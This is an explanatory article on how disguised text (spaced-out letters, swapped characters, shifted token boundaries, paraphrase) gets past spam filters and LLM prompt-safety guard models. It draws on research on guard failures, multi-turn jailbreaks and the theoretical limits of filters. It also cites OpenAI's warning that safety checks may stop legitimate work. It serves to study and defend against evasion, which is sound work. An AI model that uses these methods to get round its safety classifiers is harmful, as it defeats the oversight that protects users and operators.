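# How disguised text evades spam filters and prompt-safety classifiers

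## Text classifiers, tokens and disguised text

A text classifier is a program that assigns text to one of a small number of categories. A spam filter, for example, sorts incoming mail into spam and ordinary messages. A prompt-safety classifier, or guard model, labels a user's request to a large language model as safe or unsafe, usually before the language model answers. To get a message past either kind of classifier, people can change how they write it without changing what it says, for instance by spacing out the letters or swapping some characters for others. This is usually called obfuscation. It works when the classifier no longer recognises the text but the person or language model receiving it still does.

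### From text to label

In most classifiers of this kind, a fixed tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which can be words, parts of words, characters or bytes. The classifier looks up numbers for each token and combines them into a score, often between 0 and 1, for how likely the text is to be spam or unsafe. It then labels the text by comparing the score with a threshold that people set. A classifier can have more than one threshold. *PGuard* (2026), from Alibaba's AAIG group, describes a guard that computes a separate probability for each category of risk and flags a text when any probability reaches its category's threshold.

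In an invented example, training on old mail has given "free" a weight of 1.5 and "lottery" a weight of 2.5 in a simple word-based filter. Every message starts at −2 because most mail is harmless, so the phrase "free lottery" has a sum *s* of −2 + 1.5 + 2.5 = 2. The logistic function, 1/(1 + e^(−*s*)), converts this sum into a score of 0.88. The filter labels the phrase spam because the score is above its threshold of 0.5.

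If a spammer writes the phrase as "f r e e l o t t e r y", the filter splits it at the spaces into eleven one-letter tokens. Single letters turn up in all sorts of mail, so their weights are close to zero, the sum stays near −2 and the score falls to 0.12. The filter still has a strong weight for "free", but no token in the message matches it. A filter that only adds up weights also ignores the order of the letters, so it can't put the word back together.

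Guard models and language models mostly use subword tokenizers (commonly BPE, WordPiece or Unigram), which keep frequent words whole and split rarer ones. For example, a tokenizer might keep "free" whole but split "lottery" into "lot" and "tery". The model then processes the pieces in order, each in the context of the others, which is a large advance on adding up weights. Spacing out the letters still breaks up these pieces. As Zheng, Liu and colleagues explain in *Broken Tokens?* (2025), BPE tokens do not extend across a space, so the tokenizer cannot join the *f* to the *r* in "f r e e", and the model again receives a string of single letters. A model that takes account of order can learn to read such strings if its training contained enough of them, but one has to test whether a particular guard has learned to.

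### What evasion requires

Disguised text succeeds only if the filter misreads it and the recipient reads it correctly. A message of random letters would pass many spam filters, but its recipient couldn't understand it. Spam is written for people, most of whom can read a spaced-out word with a little effort. When the filter is a guard model, the recipient is another model with its own tokenizer and gaps in training, so evidence is also needed that the recipient model reads the disguised text correctly.

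Zheng and colleagues gave three language models questions from 20 benchmarks, leaving the text unchanged but splitting it into single-character tokens, a form the models had not been trained on. Qwen-2.5-7B kept 90.8% of its normal performance, Llama-3.1-8B 79.4% and OLMo-2-7B 62.0%. All three were instruction-tuned, meaning their developers had further trained them to answer requests. Versions without that training replied with garbled text, even when the reply showed some understanding of the question.

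This is encouraging for an attacker, but Zheng and colleagues moved the token boundaries without inserting spaces, so the string itself stayed intact, unlike "f r e e". They also worked mainly in English. *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (Ghosh and Jyothi, 2026) reports similar tests in 27 languages, with larger losses. With single-character tokens, Llama-3.1-8B lost 41.0% of its performance on average, Gemma-3-12B 20.9% and Qwen3-8B 16.1%. Languages that the tokenizer already cuts into many pieces were more sensitive. Whether the recipient can still read the text therefore depends on the model and the language, so a demonstration in English does not show that the same is true in Thai.

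The condition is nevertheless likely to hold when a small guard is placed in front of a much larger language model. Developers often train the two separately, on different data and with different tokenizers, and the larger model has usually been trained on far more unusual text. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) bases a theorem on this difference in size. It argues that a filter must use less computation than the model it protects, because a developer with an equally capable and trustworthy filter could use it in place of the model. The model can therefore do some computation that the filter cannot.

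The proof fills this gap with a time-lock puzzle, a cryptographic device that is quick to make but takes a set amount of computation to open. An attacker hides a request inside the puzzle. A model that runs for long enough opens it and follows the request, while a filter that runs significantly faster cannot tell the prompt from an innocent one. The theorem is that, if time-lock puzzles exist, then for any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts there are a language model and a source of adversarial prompts for which no such filter works.

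Ball and colleagues prove only that there is some language model for which filters fail if they use less computation than the model and have no access to its internals. They concede that the model they construct may behave in a contrived way. Their result rules out a general guarantee for such filters, but it has much less bearing on spaced-out letters, which take hardly any computation to rejoin. A filter that fails on those was probably trained on too few examples, a problem that can hopefully be fixed.

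### Three families of change, and paraphrase

| Change | "free lottery" becomes | What differs |
|---|---|---|
| Splitting words | f r e e l o t t e r y | Spaces or punctuation inside the words |
| Inserting or swapping characters | fr3e lotttery | Some of the characters |
| Moving token boundaries | fr + ee + lott + ery | The tokens; the visible text can stay the same |
| Paraphrase | a prize draw that costs nothing to enter | The wording |

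*Guarding the Guardrails* (2025), by Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues, classifies the techniques that 48 students in Rome used against an Italian language model. The first two rows have counterparts in its separate categories of "token splitting" and "surface obfuscation". Surface obfuscation covers misspellings and substituted characters, including lookalike letters. Invisible characters also belong in the second row, and Unicode normalisation can partly remove them.

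Moving token boundaries is the least intuitive of the changes. Ghosh and Jyothi call the sequence that a tokenizer produces for a string its canonical tokenization. Every other sequence of tokens from the same vocabulary that spells the same string is non-canonical, and the number of these grows exponentially with the length of the text. Someone typing into a chat window cannot choose a non-canonical sequence, because the service runs its own tokenizer on the text. Choosing one requires feeding tokens directly to the model, which anyone can do if its weights are public. A chat user can move token boundaries only by changing characters. The families of changes therefore overlap (a space in the middle of a word splits it and also alters its tokens), but this third family is worth keeping separate because a barely visible change can produce a quite different sequence of tokens.

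Giarrusso and colleagues group "semantic rewriting", rewording that preserves the intent, with the other techniques, but this grouping is a poor fit for explaining why guards fail. A paraphrase uses ordinary words and ordinary tokens, so a guard that passes it has misclassified their meaning. A defender can try to undo the other changes before classification, by deleting stray characters or closing gaps between letters, but a paraphrase contains nothing comparable to undo.

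### Counting the errors

A classifier's false negative rate is the share of harmful texts that it passes as safe, and its false positive rate is the share of harmless texts that it flags. Moving the classifier's threshold to lower one rate raises the other. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a report from the company Astroware AI on its own guard models, gives a false positive rate of 4.3% and a false negative rate of 9.5% for the smaller model, averaged over seven benchmarks. According to the report, the difficult cases are near the boundary of the policy, where a journalist or a security engineer uses the same words as someone with bad intentions.

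If harmful requests are rare, a guard that flags 4.3% of harmless prompts can raise far more false alarms than correct ones. Suppose that a service receives a million prompts a day and that one in a thousand is harmful. At the rates just given, the guard would catch 905 harmful prompts and flag about 43,000 harmless ones. The rate of false alarms on real traffic can also differ greatly from the rate on a benchmark. *PGuard* reports that Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B, a widely used guard, flagged 0.43% of the queries in Alpaca, a collection of simple instructions, and 13.02% of those in WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. The test counted both sets as benign, so the second figure overstates the rate of false alarms if some of the WildChat queries were in fact unsafe.

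Many developers condense the results into an F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged texts that are unsafe) and recall (the share of unsafe texts that the guard flags). The score makes guards easy to compare, but it does not measure how well they detect disguised unsafe text.

The evasion rate is the share of inputs a classifier had detected that it labels harmless after obfuscation. Suppose a guard flags 90 of 100 harmful prompts, and 36 of those 90 pass once all 100 are disguised. The evasion rate is 40%. If the ten prompts the guard originally missed still get through, the false negative rate on the disguised set is 46%. Anyone comparing published results has to check which of the two rates a paper reports. An evasion rate also means little without a false positive rate. A guard that flags every text with unusual spacing would have an evasion rate of zero for prompts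 disguised that way, but it would also block people who paste in badly scanned documents.

None of these measures shows what the language model did with the text. In *SoK*, a survey and comparison of guards, Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025) therefore measured both how often an attack passed the guard and how often it passed and also drew a harmful answer from the model. One of their test sets was 315 harmful prompts in Bengali from MultiJail. Prompt Guard, a small classifier from Meta, let all of them through. The model behind it, Llama-3-8B, gave a harmful answer to 4.4% of them, the same rate as with no guard. The figures don't show whether the model refused the rest or understood Bengali too poorly to give a useful answer. The scoring was also strict, since another model graded each answer from 1 to 5 and only a 5 counted as a successful attack.

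Prompts in Bengali are translated, not disguised, but the same reasoning applies to disguised text. A flipped label shows that the filter misclassified the text, but not whether the language model understood the request or would have complied. It isn't safe to assume that the model will refuse, either. In the same comparison, an attack called X-Teaming, which spreads a request over several turns and adapts to the replies, passed Prompt Guard every time and succeeded in 91% of cases.

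### Guard models in a deployed system

Wang and colleagues distinguish guards that check the prompt before the language model receives it, guards that examine the model's internal states while it runs, and guards that check the finished answer. Checking the prompt is generally fastest, because a blocked prompt never uses the large model's time, whereas a guard on the output has to wait for the answer. If a guard's verdict is "unsafe", the operator can refuse the request, log it, send it to another model or pass it on for further review.

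Large providers combine several of these defences. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published shortly before the release of its Astra model, lists refusals trained into the model, safety classifiers around it, and detection of abuse after the fact. For its previous model, GPT-5.6, the company had added classifiers that work on internal activations. Providers need several layers because each one misses some attacks. On OpenAI's jailbreak tests for cyberattacks, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59% of the requests and Astra 91.5%, leaving the rest for other layers to catch. OpenAI also warns that the checks may slow down or stop legitimate work, including some not directly related to cybersecurity.

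Most guards in such systems are small compared with the models they protect, because larger ones would add cost and delay. An input guard runs on every request, and nearly all requests are harmless. *RealGuard* (2026) gives 29 milliseconds per decision for the 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3 and 62 for the 12-billion-parameter Llama Guard 4. GuardReasoner, an 8-billion-parameter guard that writes out its reasoning before the verdict, needed 792 milliseconds. In *PGuard*'s measurements, running a second large model as a guard raised the cost of serving to as much as 2.7 times that of the protected model alone. Even ordinary guards are not cheap to host. According to *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* (2026), current ones have between 1 and 9 billion parameters and need a graphics processor to answer quickly enough, since a verdict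 takes on the order of seconds on an ordinary processor.

Developers have responded by building even smaller guards. *GLiGuard* (2026) describes a guard with 0.3 billion parameters that has an average F1 of 87.7 on prompts, compared with 89.4 for the best model in its comparison. Its delay is up to 16.6 times shorter than that of guards built on language models. *Reflex-Guard* (2026) uses a model with 33 million parameters to turn the prompt into numbers and a very light classifier to score them, so it can run on commodity hardware without sending prompts to an outside service. By the developers' own figures, a small guard loses little accuracy on standard benchmarks, but these results don't show how well it handles text that someone has deliberately spaced out.

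The guard in *PGuard* avoids the need for a separate model by taking its input from the internal states of the language model it protects. The variant that its developers highlight has a serving overhead of 3.6% for text. Because the guard works from the same tokens as the protected model, an attacker cannot exploit a difference between two tokenizers. It might still misjudge the model's interpretation of the text, and the paper's jailbreak tests used only static attacks that did not adapt to the guard.

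The same paper also tests a way to use large guards with less computation, in which the built-in guard screens everything and a slower external model reviews only what the first one flags. On ordinary traffic, this sent 0.215% of the answers to the second stage. On a set of jailbreak prompts, the average score rose from 95.16 to 96.72, entirely because the second model cleared false alarms. Since the second model receives only flagged text, anything that gets past the first guard gets past the whole system.

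## Spam filters and disguised words, 2002–2007

Spammers were splitting and respelling words long before language models had prompt-safety classifiers, and the spam filters of the time were simple enough that the effect of a disguised word can be calculated by hand. *A Plan for Spam*, by the programmer Paul Graham (2002), describes one of the best known. Graham had spent about six months writing rules for individual features of spam. A rule that looked only for the word "click" caught 79.7% of his spam and wrongly flagged 1.2% of his good mail. The last few percent of spam were much harder to catch, and stricter rules flagged more good mail, so he replaced the rules with a program that learned from his own mail which words indicated spam.

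### How Graham's filter scores a message

Graham started with about 4,000 spam messages and 4,000 good ones. His filter cuts each message, including the headers, into tokens made of letters, digits, dashes, apostrophes and dollar signs. Any other character counts as a gap between tokens. The filter then counts how often each token occurs in the two collections. If a token occurs *b* times in *B* spam messages and *g* times in *G* good ones, its spam probability is

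*p* = (*b*/*B*) / (*b*/*B* + 2*g*/*G*)

Doubling the count from good mail biases the filter in its favour, because most users mind losing a real message far more than receiving spam. Suppose that "lottery" occurs 190 times in the 4,000 spam messages and 5 times in the 4,000 good ones. Its probability is 190/(190 + 10), or 0.95. Graham also kept every probability between 0.01 and 0.99, so a word that occurs only in spam gets 0.99. The filter gives 0.4 to any word that has occurred fewer than about five times. He found that value by trial and error, and reasoned that an unfamiliar word is probably fairly innocent because spammers keep using the same words.

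To score a new message, the filter takes the fifteen tokens whose probabilities are furthest from 0.5 and combines those probabilities by Bayes' rule. The easiest way to do this by hand is to convert each probability to odds, *p*/(1 − *p*), multiply the odds together and convert the product back to a probability. This treats the words as independent evidence, which they aren't, but it worked well enough. Graham treated a message as spam if it scored above 0.9, and reported that the filter missed fewer than 5 spams in 1,000 and flagged no good mail. He trained and tested the filter on his own mail, and thought everyone should train their filter on their own mail too.

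### A disguised word before and after the filter learns it

In an invented five-word message, "free", "lottery" and "prize" each have a probability of 0.95, and the other two words are names that the filter has no record of, at 0.4. These probabilities correspond to odds of 19 and 2/3. Multiplying the odds for all five words gives 19 × 19 × 19 × 2/3 × 2/3, or about 3,048. This is a score of 0.9997, so the filter blocks the message.

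The spammer respells the three words that indicated spam, using spellings the filter has no record of. All five words then have a spam probability of 0.4, so the odds that the message is spam are (2/3)⁵, or about 0.13. This gives a score of 0.12, which is low enough for the message to pass easily.

Some users report it, though, and the spammer keeps sending it. Once each respelled form has turned up about five times in spam and never in good mail, its probability is 0.99 and its odds are 99. The product is now 99 × 99 × 99 × 2/3 × 2/3, or about 431,000, and the score exceeds 0.99999. The disguised message is now more obviously spam than the original, because people sometimes write "lottery" to their friends but almost never write "l0ttery". Graham made the same point about a respelled obscenity, which he called "far more damning evidence" than the normal spelling.

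How well the filter can learn a disguise depends on the tokens the disguise produces. Graham's rules treat "l0ttery" as a single new token, and "l-o-t-t-e-r-y" as another, because dashes can be part of a token. Putting spaces between the letters leaves only single letters, which are too common in ordinary mail for the filter to learn much from them. Running words together also makes spam harder to detect. In Graham's example, two pornographic words are joined in a web address, and the unseen compound scores 0.4, while its two halves would together score 0.9998. He suggested splitting such names into their parts, but noted that this takes a lot of computation in the general case.

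A spammer can also try to stay ahead of filters by never disguising a word the same way twice. *Fighting spam with data compression models* (Bratko, 2006) cites a count of about 1.3 × 10²¹ legible ways to spell "viagra", far more than a spammer could use. Sharma and Lewis, who worked at the mail-security company Proofpoint, wrote in *Exploiting spammers' tactics of obfuscations for better corporate level spam filtering* that filters lagged behind because developers added disguised words only after those words had appeared in spam.

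But the five-word message got through only because it had nothing else in it. Graham's filter also reads an email's headers, which include the names of servers and mailing programs, and respelling "lottery" doesn't change those. If three header tokens have spam probabilities of 0.99 and the other twelve tokens are unseen and get 0.4 each, the email still scores 0.9999.

Graham later made the tokens more specific. *Better Bayesian Filtering* gives "free!!" a spam probability of 0.9999, "Free" 0.9198 and "free" 0.6546, where the 2002 filter gave all three 0.7602. This makes odd spelling and punctuation useful as evidence. But each form also appears less often in the training mail, so the filter will receive more forms that were absent from it.

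### Disguising words compared with adding them

Wittel and Wu were also skeptical of disguise in *On Attacking Statistical Spam Filters* (2004). They listed splitting words with spaces and substituting letters among the usual tricks, and argued that most simple tricks fail because they leave traces unique to spam. Their experiment tested the effect of adding innocent words to a spam (an early good-word attack), not this argument.

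Wittel and Wu started with a spam of a few lines that was caught by two open-source statistical filters, SpamBayes and CRM114, both trained on 3,000 spam messages and 3,000 good ones. They added between 10 and 400 random words, taken either from a dictionary or from a list of common English words, and made 1,000 versions for each number of added words. CRM114 caught every version. SpamBayes, which can also label mail "unsure", did much worse. Meyer (2004), in *Wittel/Wu article on statistical attacks*, a post to the SpamBayes developers' mailing list, repeated the test with common words and got broadly the same result. The table gives the number of versions, out of 1,000, that SpamBayes passed as good mail.

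| Words added | Dictionary words | Common words | Common words, after training on the original spam | Common words, Meyer's rerun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 319 |
| 100 | 0 | 943 | 735 | 781 |
| 200 | 269 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 986 |
| 400 | 858 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 975 |

Graham had expected padding to fail. His *Plan for Spam FAQ* says that spammers would also have to remove the bad words, because the filter counts only the fifteen words that most strongly indicate spam or good mail, and neutral words are never among them. The common words in this test were evidently not neutral. Many were typical of the good mail that SpamBayes had trained on, so they counted as evidence that a message was legitimate, and training the filter on the original spam did little to change that. Respelling a word can at most remove evidence that a message is spam. Wittel and Wu left for later work a test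 of the filter after training on the padded versions too.

The test may exaggerate the problem. According to Virus Bulletin's *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006), critics objected that the test messages had minimal headers, although most Bayesian filters rely heavily on headers. In Meyer's rerun, the spam scored only 0.93 before he added anything, which is far from certain, whereas it had scored 1.0 for Wittel and Wu. Meyer also questioned their training method, which apparently used every message in the collection. In an earlier experiment that Virus Bulletin describes, random words were added to a small spam message, and only 0.04% of the modified messages were delivered.

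Ozkan and colleagues later directly compared disguising words with adding words. They tried four attacks on naive Bayes filters, the family that includes Graham's, and on support vector machines, another standard type of classifier. According to the summary in *A Comprehensive Analysis of Adversarial Attacks against Spam Filters* (Hotoğlu, Sen and Can, 2025), splitting and obfuscating words had limited effects, but adding or substituting words reduced accuracy significantly. The summary gives no figures for the difference. The same paper also describes an experiment by Kuchipudi and colleagues in which messages with spaced-out spam words did get past a Bayesian filter.

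These two results may well be compatible. Ozkan and colleagues used email, while Kuchipudi and colleagues used text messages, which are short and have no email headers, so they are much closer to the five-word example. Disguise is probably a weak attack when the rest of the message contains other signs of spam, and a strong one when the disguised words are nearly all the evidence. Chatbot prompts are often more like text messages in this respect.

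### Restoring the words

Lee and Ng (2005), in *Spam Deobfuscation using a Hidden Markov Model*, accepted that a filter can learn a disguise from examples. After a few spams containing "mort gage", it will treat "mort" and "gage" as signs of spam. But they doubted that any filter would see enough of the possible disguises in a reasonable time. Hand-written patterns were no better. A rule generator used with the SpamAssassin filter missed 6 of Lee and Ng's 12 sample disguises. Lee and Ng proposed restoring the original words first and then giving the restored text to an ordinary filter.

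Their program is a hidden Markov model, which means that it treats the intended letters as hidden states and the characters in the message as evidence about them. Suppose that the message contains "l0t*tery". Starting at the beginning of a dictionary word, the model can move to the word's next letter and produce a character for it, such as "0" for *o*. It can also stay on the same letter and produce a stray character, here the asterisk, or move on without producing anything, which accounts for missing letters. Each of these moves has a probability. For an observed text *o*, the program searches for the reading *x* with the highest value of

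*P*(*x*) × *P*(*o* | *x*)

*P*(*x*) is higher for words common in ordinary mail, and *P*(*o* | *x*) is higher for more plausible disguises. The program processes a whole line at a time and must identify where words begin and end, so it treats a space inside a word as another possible stray character.

Lee and Ng arranged the dictionary's 45,475 words as a tree so that words with the same beginning shared states, which still left 110,919 states. They had only 160 lines of disguised spam for training, aligned by hand with the intended text. These were far too few to show every substitution, so Lee and Ng estimated the probabilities from how similar two characters look or sound. The model could then accept "<" for *c* even if no spammer in the training lines had used it. Surprisingly, similarity mattered little. A version that checked only whether two characters were identical restored 86.7%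 of disguised words, and modeling which kinds of stray character to expect raised this to 93.1%. All the other features, including similarity, together added less than one percentage point.

The program restored 796 of the 849 disguised words (93.8%) in a test set of 606 lines of real spam, a good result for text that an ordinary tokenizer cannot handle. It did best on words with inserted characters (96.0%) and words with spaces added or removed (95.6%), and worse on misspellings (91.5%) and substitutions (90.9%).

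It also got about 5% of the undisguised words wrong. Many of these were missing from the dictionary: "caliphate" became "calibrate" and "panasonic" became "pan sonic". Lee and Ng built a second version that could also spell out unknown words letter by letter. It got more words right overall (95.6% against 94.5%) but restored fewer of the disguised ones (92.0%), because it sometimes accepted a disguise as a new word. They thought the first version was good enough for spam, since the words that matter are in the dictionary or easy to add. They had never seen the first version turn an innocent unknown word into a spam word. But they didn't run a spam filter on the restored text, so their results don't show how much more spam a filter would have caught.

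Lee and Ng also trained a simple classifier to flag disguised text without restoring it, using the number of symbols inside words, the average word length, the number of words missing from the dictionary and the number of tokens. It was right on 70% of lines in a test where half the lines were disguised and guessing would give 50%. A variant of the hidden Markov model reached 84%. Ordinary mail is full of misspellings, emoticons, strange web addresses and signatures, which are hard to distinguish from disguise without interpreting the text. Odd-looking text in general therefore isn't strong evidence of spam, although a particular respelling that has appeared only in spam is.

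The restorer's main practical problem was speed. The straightforward version handled about 10 characters a second. Dropping unlikely readings during the search raised that to 240, still ten seconds for a message of 2,400 characters. In slides published by Virus Bulletin, Sharma and Lewis called the method accurate but much too slow for a company's mail. In *Dynamically Weighted Hidden Markov Model for Spam Deobfuscation* (2007), Lee, Jeong and Choi reduced the number of states by grouping those that produce characters with the same probabilities.

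### Filters without words

Bratko's solution was to model characters instead of words. A text compressor gives short codes to likely characters and long codes to unlikely ones, so it needs a model that predicts the next character. Bratko trained one such model on spam and another on good mail, then labelled each new message according to which model assigned it the higher probability.

The ideal code for a text of probability *f* is −log₂ *f* bits long, so more probable text compresses better. If a 12-character phrase takes 2 bits per character under the spam model and 3 under the good-mail model, the totals are 24 and 36 bits. The 12-bit difference means the phrase is 2¹², or 4,096, times as probable under the spam model.

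The method he used, prediction by partial matching, predicts each character from up to six preceding ones. If that sequence occurred in the training mail, the model uses the counts of the characters that followed it. Suppose a sequence occurred ten times, followed by *e* eight times and by *o* twice. The model subtracts half from each count, giving *e* a probability of 7.5/10 and *o* 1.5/10. The remaining 1/10 is divided among all the other characters, in proportions calculated from a shorter sequence.

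This explains why a respelled word does less harm here than in Graham's filter. A changed character is hard to predict and makes the next few characters harder to predict, but later predictions are unaffected. The model also learns patterns of punctuation and spacing. Spacing out every letter disrupts its predictions more, because six characters then cover only three letters, but a model trained on spam with other spaced-out words should still find the alternation of letters and spaces more likely in spam than in good mail. Because the method needs no word boundaries, one can apply it unchanged to a language written without them, such as the Chinese in the TREC 2006 spam corpus.

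TREC, the Text Retrieval Conference, held its first large test of spam filters in 2005. Cormack (2006), in *The TREC 2005 Spam Filter Evaluation Track*, reports that 17 organisations submitted 53 filters, and singles out compression as a technique worth pursuing. The filters classified 318,482 messages in date order and were told after each one whether it was spam. When the threshold was set to wrongly flag 1 in 1,000 good messages, Bratko's filter missed 3.78% of the spam, CRM114 missed 3.46% and SpamBayes missed 9.10%. At 1 in 10,000, Bratko's filter missed 19.81%, compared with 29.30% for CRM114 and 77.77% for SpamBayes.

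Bratko, Cormack and colleagues (2006), in *Spam Filtering Using Statistical Data Compression Models*, later compared two compression methods with six established filters on TREC's public collection. At 1 false positive in 1,000, the compression filters missed between 1.2% and 1.8% of the spam, and the established filters missed between 2.6% and 6.9%. These figures cover all spam, disguised or not, so they don't measure how much of the advantage came from coping with disguise. They also tested the effect of noise in the text and concluded that compression models are robust to the kind spammers introduce.

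The evidence supports a fairly strong claim, but Bratko's statement that "any form of obfuscation only makes it easier" for the filter to recognise spam seems too strong. It is probably true of disguises that resemble those in the training spam, and the TREC filters could learn from the correct label they received after every message. A new kind of disguise could be about equally improbable under the models of spam and legitimate mail, and would then hide the word without making the message look more like spam.

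### Neural filters in 2025

Hotoğlu and colleagues tested six neural filters. One was DistilBERT, a small language model already trained on general text, and the other five learned only from the spam collections. Without an attack, all six were between 97.2% and 99.1% accurate on mail from the Enron collection. A cleaning step removed punctuation and numbers before the filters split the text into words.

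For the attacks, Hotoğlu and colleagues used one of the filters to score each word by itself, then altered the highest-scoring words in spam and the lowest-scoring words in good mail. Inserting random letters, equal to 30% of a word's length, lowered accuracy to 63.7% for DistilBERT and 64.4% for an LSTM, a network that processes words in sequence. The other four filters fell to between 77.1% and 85.4%. Replacing the words with synonyms had little effect, partly because many of them had no synonym to use, and all six filters stayed above 93%.

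The choice of words made a very large difference. When the researchers chose the words by either of two other methods, inserting letters in the same way left the LSTM about 96% accurate. So an attacker who can't find out which words a filter relies on may achieve little by misspelling words.

Adding an innocent sentence to spam left five of the six filters above 91%. (The results give 59% for the sixth, though the text describes all six as highly resilient.) Disguising words therefore lowered the scores of most of these filters more than padding did, the reverse of what Ozkan and colleagues had found. Hotoğlu and colleagues trained the filters on intact mail and altered only the test messages, so every misspelling was new to the filters. That probably explains the result, because a word-based neural network can do no more with an unknown word than Graham's filter could. The results apply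 to the first day of an attack, before users have reported it. It is also doubtful how much of the altered text a person could read, since at 30% "localhost" became "loscahblhost".

For most of the filters, accuracy fell most on undisguised mail. The researchers had GPT-3.5, an OpenAI language model, write 500 spam messages and 500 ordinary ones, then tested the filters they had trained on the Enron mail. DistilBERT classified 71.0% of the messages correctly. The other five filters classified between 32.2% and 45.6% correctly, below the 50% expected from random guessing.

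## Two formal models of evading a filter

Experiments like these measure how well one disguise worked against one filter, but not which disguise a spammer should choose when several would work, or how a defender should prepare for that choice. Researchers at the University of Washington and Microsoft Research treated both questions as mathematical problems. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) models spam filtering as a game in which the spammer and the defender each know exactly what the other stands to gain and lose. *Adversarial Learning* (Lowd and Meek, 2005) gives the spammer only the filter's verdicts. It proves that, if no change to the message is worse for the spammer than any other, these verdicts are enough to evade a very common type of filter with at most twice the minimum number of changes.

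### The spammer's cheapest change

In the 2004 game, a message is a list of features, such as which words it contains. Call the original message *x*, the version the spammer sends *x*′, the filter's label *C*(*x*′) and the true class *y*. For each message, the payoffs are

defender: *u*(*C*(*x*′), *y*) − *V*

spammer: *v*(*C*(*x*′), *y*) − *W*(*x*, *x*′)

The defender's *u* is positive for a correct label and negative for a mistake. *V* is the cost of measuring the features, which is negligible for email but matters in fields such as counter-terrorism, where a measurement can take many staff. The spammer's *v* is high when spam gets through. *W* is the total cost of the spammer's changes, and each feature has its own cost. It mainly represents sales lost when the changes make an advertisement hard to understand. Both players try to maximise their average payoff over all messages. The spammer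 cannot alter other people's legitimate mail.

The filter is a naive Bayes classifier, like Graham's. Taking logarithms turns its product of odds into a sum, so each word adds or subtracts points, and the filter flags a message whose total exceeds a threshold. The threshold depends on the defender's payoffs. Suppose a correct label is worth 1, passing a spam message −1, and flagging a good message −10. The filter should then flag a message only if it is more than (1 + 10)/(1 + 1), or 5.5, times as likely to be spam as good mail. If flagging a good message is worth −1,000 instead, the required ratio rises to 500.5.

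Dalvi and colleagues call the spammer's best response the minimum cost camouflage, the lowest-cost set of changes that brings the score down to the threshold. In an invented example, a message scores 4.0 points over the threshold. Disguising word A removes 3.0 points at a cost of 2.0, disguising word B removes 2.0 points at a cost of 1.0, and adding an innocent word removes 1.0 point at a cost of 0.8.

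| Changes | Points removed | Cost | Filter's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disguise A | 3.0 | 2.0 | spam |
| Disguise B, add the innocent word | 3.0 | 1.8 | spam |
| Disguise A, add the innocent word | 4.0 | 2.8 | good mail |
| Disguise A and B | 5.0 | 3.0 | good mail |
| All three | 6.0 | 3.8 | good mail |

The lowest-cost change that gets the message past the filter is to disguise A and add the innocent word, for a total of 2.8. If getting the message through is worth less than that, the spammer sends it unaltered or gives up. Starting with word B raises the total to 3.0, even though B removes the most points per unit of cost. The spammer therefore has to consider the changes together, as in the knapsack problem. The general problem is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every large case quickly. With some rounding, Dalvi and colleagues could still solve it in under 5 milliseconds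 per email in two of their three test scenarios, and in about half a second in the other.

Now suppose a new defence raises one of the three prices by 1.2. If it raises the price of adding the innocent word, the spammer switches to disguising A and B, and the total rises only from 2.8 to 3.0. Raising the price of disguising B has no effect, because the spammer wasn't disguising B. Raising the price of disguising A increases the total by the full 1.2, to 4.0, because every sufficient set includes A. A spammer for whom success is worth 3.5 would give up only in this last case. So a defence that blocks one kind of disguise may achieve very little if another kind works at a slightly higher price.

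### The defender's reply

The defender can anticipate all this. When a message arrives, the improved filter considers every original that the spammer would have turned into it, and adds up their probabilities:

*P*′(*x*′ | spam) = the sum of *P*(*x* | spam) over every *x* whose best alteration is *x*′

The sum includes *x*′ itself if the spammer would have sent it unaltered. The probability of the message among good mail stays the same, since nobody has altered the good mail.

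Suppose that, in a million messages, a certain text occurs three times as good mail and once as spam. An ordinary filter passes it. But the spammer writes two advertisements that are more blatant, which occur 12 and 7 times in a million, and this text is the easiest disguise for both. The improved filter therefore compares 1 + 12 + 7 = 20 spam messages with 3 good ones. The ratio is 6.7, above the threshold of 5.5 calculated earlier, so the filter flags the text.

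A long message could have come from a huge number of originals. Dalvi and colleagues reduce the search by proving that if a message is the lowest-cost camouflage of some original, it is also the lowest-cost camouflage of every version partway between the two. Testing single changes is therefore enough to find which features the spammer might have altered. The proof assumes that changing a feature directly never costs more than changing it in two steps.

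They tested the reply on Ling-Spam, a collection of 2,412 messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spams. The spammer gained 20 points for each spam that got through and, depending on the method, lost 1 point per added word, 0.1 per added character, or 1 per word replaced with a synonym. The table shows how many spams each filter missed when the penalty for flagging good mail was 10.

| Spammer's changes | Ordinary filter | Filter with the reply |
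|---|---|---|
| None | 94 | not reported |
| Adding words, priced per word | 481 | 93 |
| Adding words, priced per character | 477 | 94 |
| Replacing words with synonyms | 408 | 164 |

Adding words got every spam message past the ordinary filter, but the countermeasure brought the number of missed messages back to almost exactly its level before the attack. The countermeasure was less effective against synonyms, though it still caught about two thirds of the spam. Dalvi and colleagues mention spammers who break up words with punctuation, but their three scenarios test only added words and synonyms.

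The reply also reduced false positives from two to none in both word-adding scenarios. Dalvi and colleagues explain that a spammer is unlikely to send spam unaltered, so a message that looks like undisguised spam is more likely to be good mail. Taken literally, their formula gives a probability of zero to any undisguised spam that the spammer could profitably have disguised, so a lazy spammer who sent the original advertisement would get it through. The reply works well against the spammer it assumes, but could do worse than an ordinary filter against a less competent one.

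### Learning from yes-or-no answers

Lowd and Meek objected to the 2004 game mainly because spammers rarely have perfect knowledge of a filter. In their model, the spammer starts with one message that the filter flags and one that it passes. The spammer can find out how the filter labels any other message, for example by sending it to a test account. The model also includes an ideal message, which is the advertisement as the spammer would like to send it, and a penalty for each departure from it.

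The minimal adversarial cost is the lowest cost of any message the filter passes. The spammer must find a message at that cost, or within a fixed factor of it, using a number of queries that grows only polynomially with the number of features and the size of the filter's description. Lowd and Meek call this adversarial classifier reverse engineering, or ACRE. It is less demanding than copying the filter because the spammer needs only one low-cost message that passes.

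Some filters resist this attack. If a filter passes only two messages and the spammer already has the less desirable one, the spammer can find the other only by luck or an exponentially long search. Such a filter would be useless for email. Linear filters, such as naive Bayes, add up a weight for each feature. They are much more practical but also much easier to exploit.

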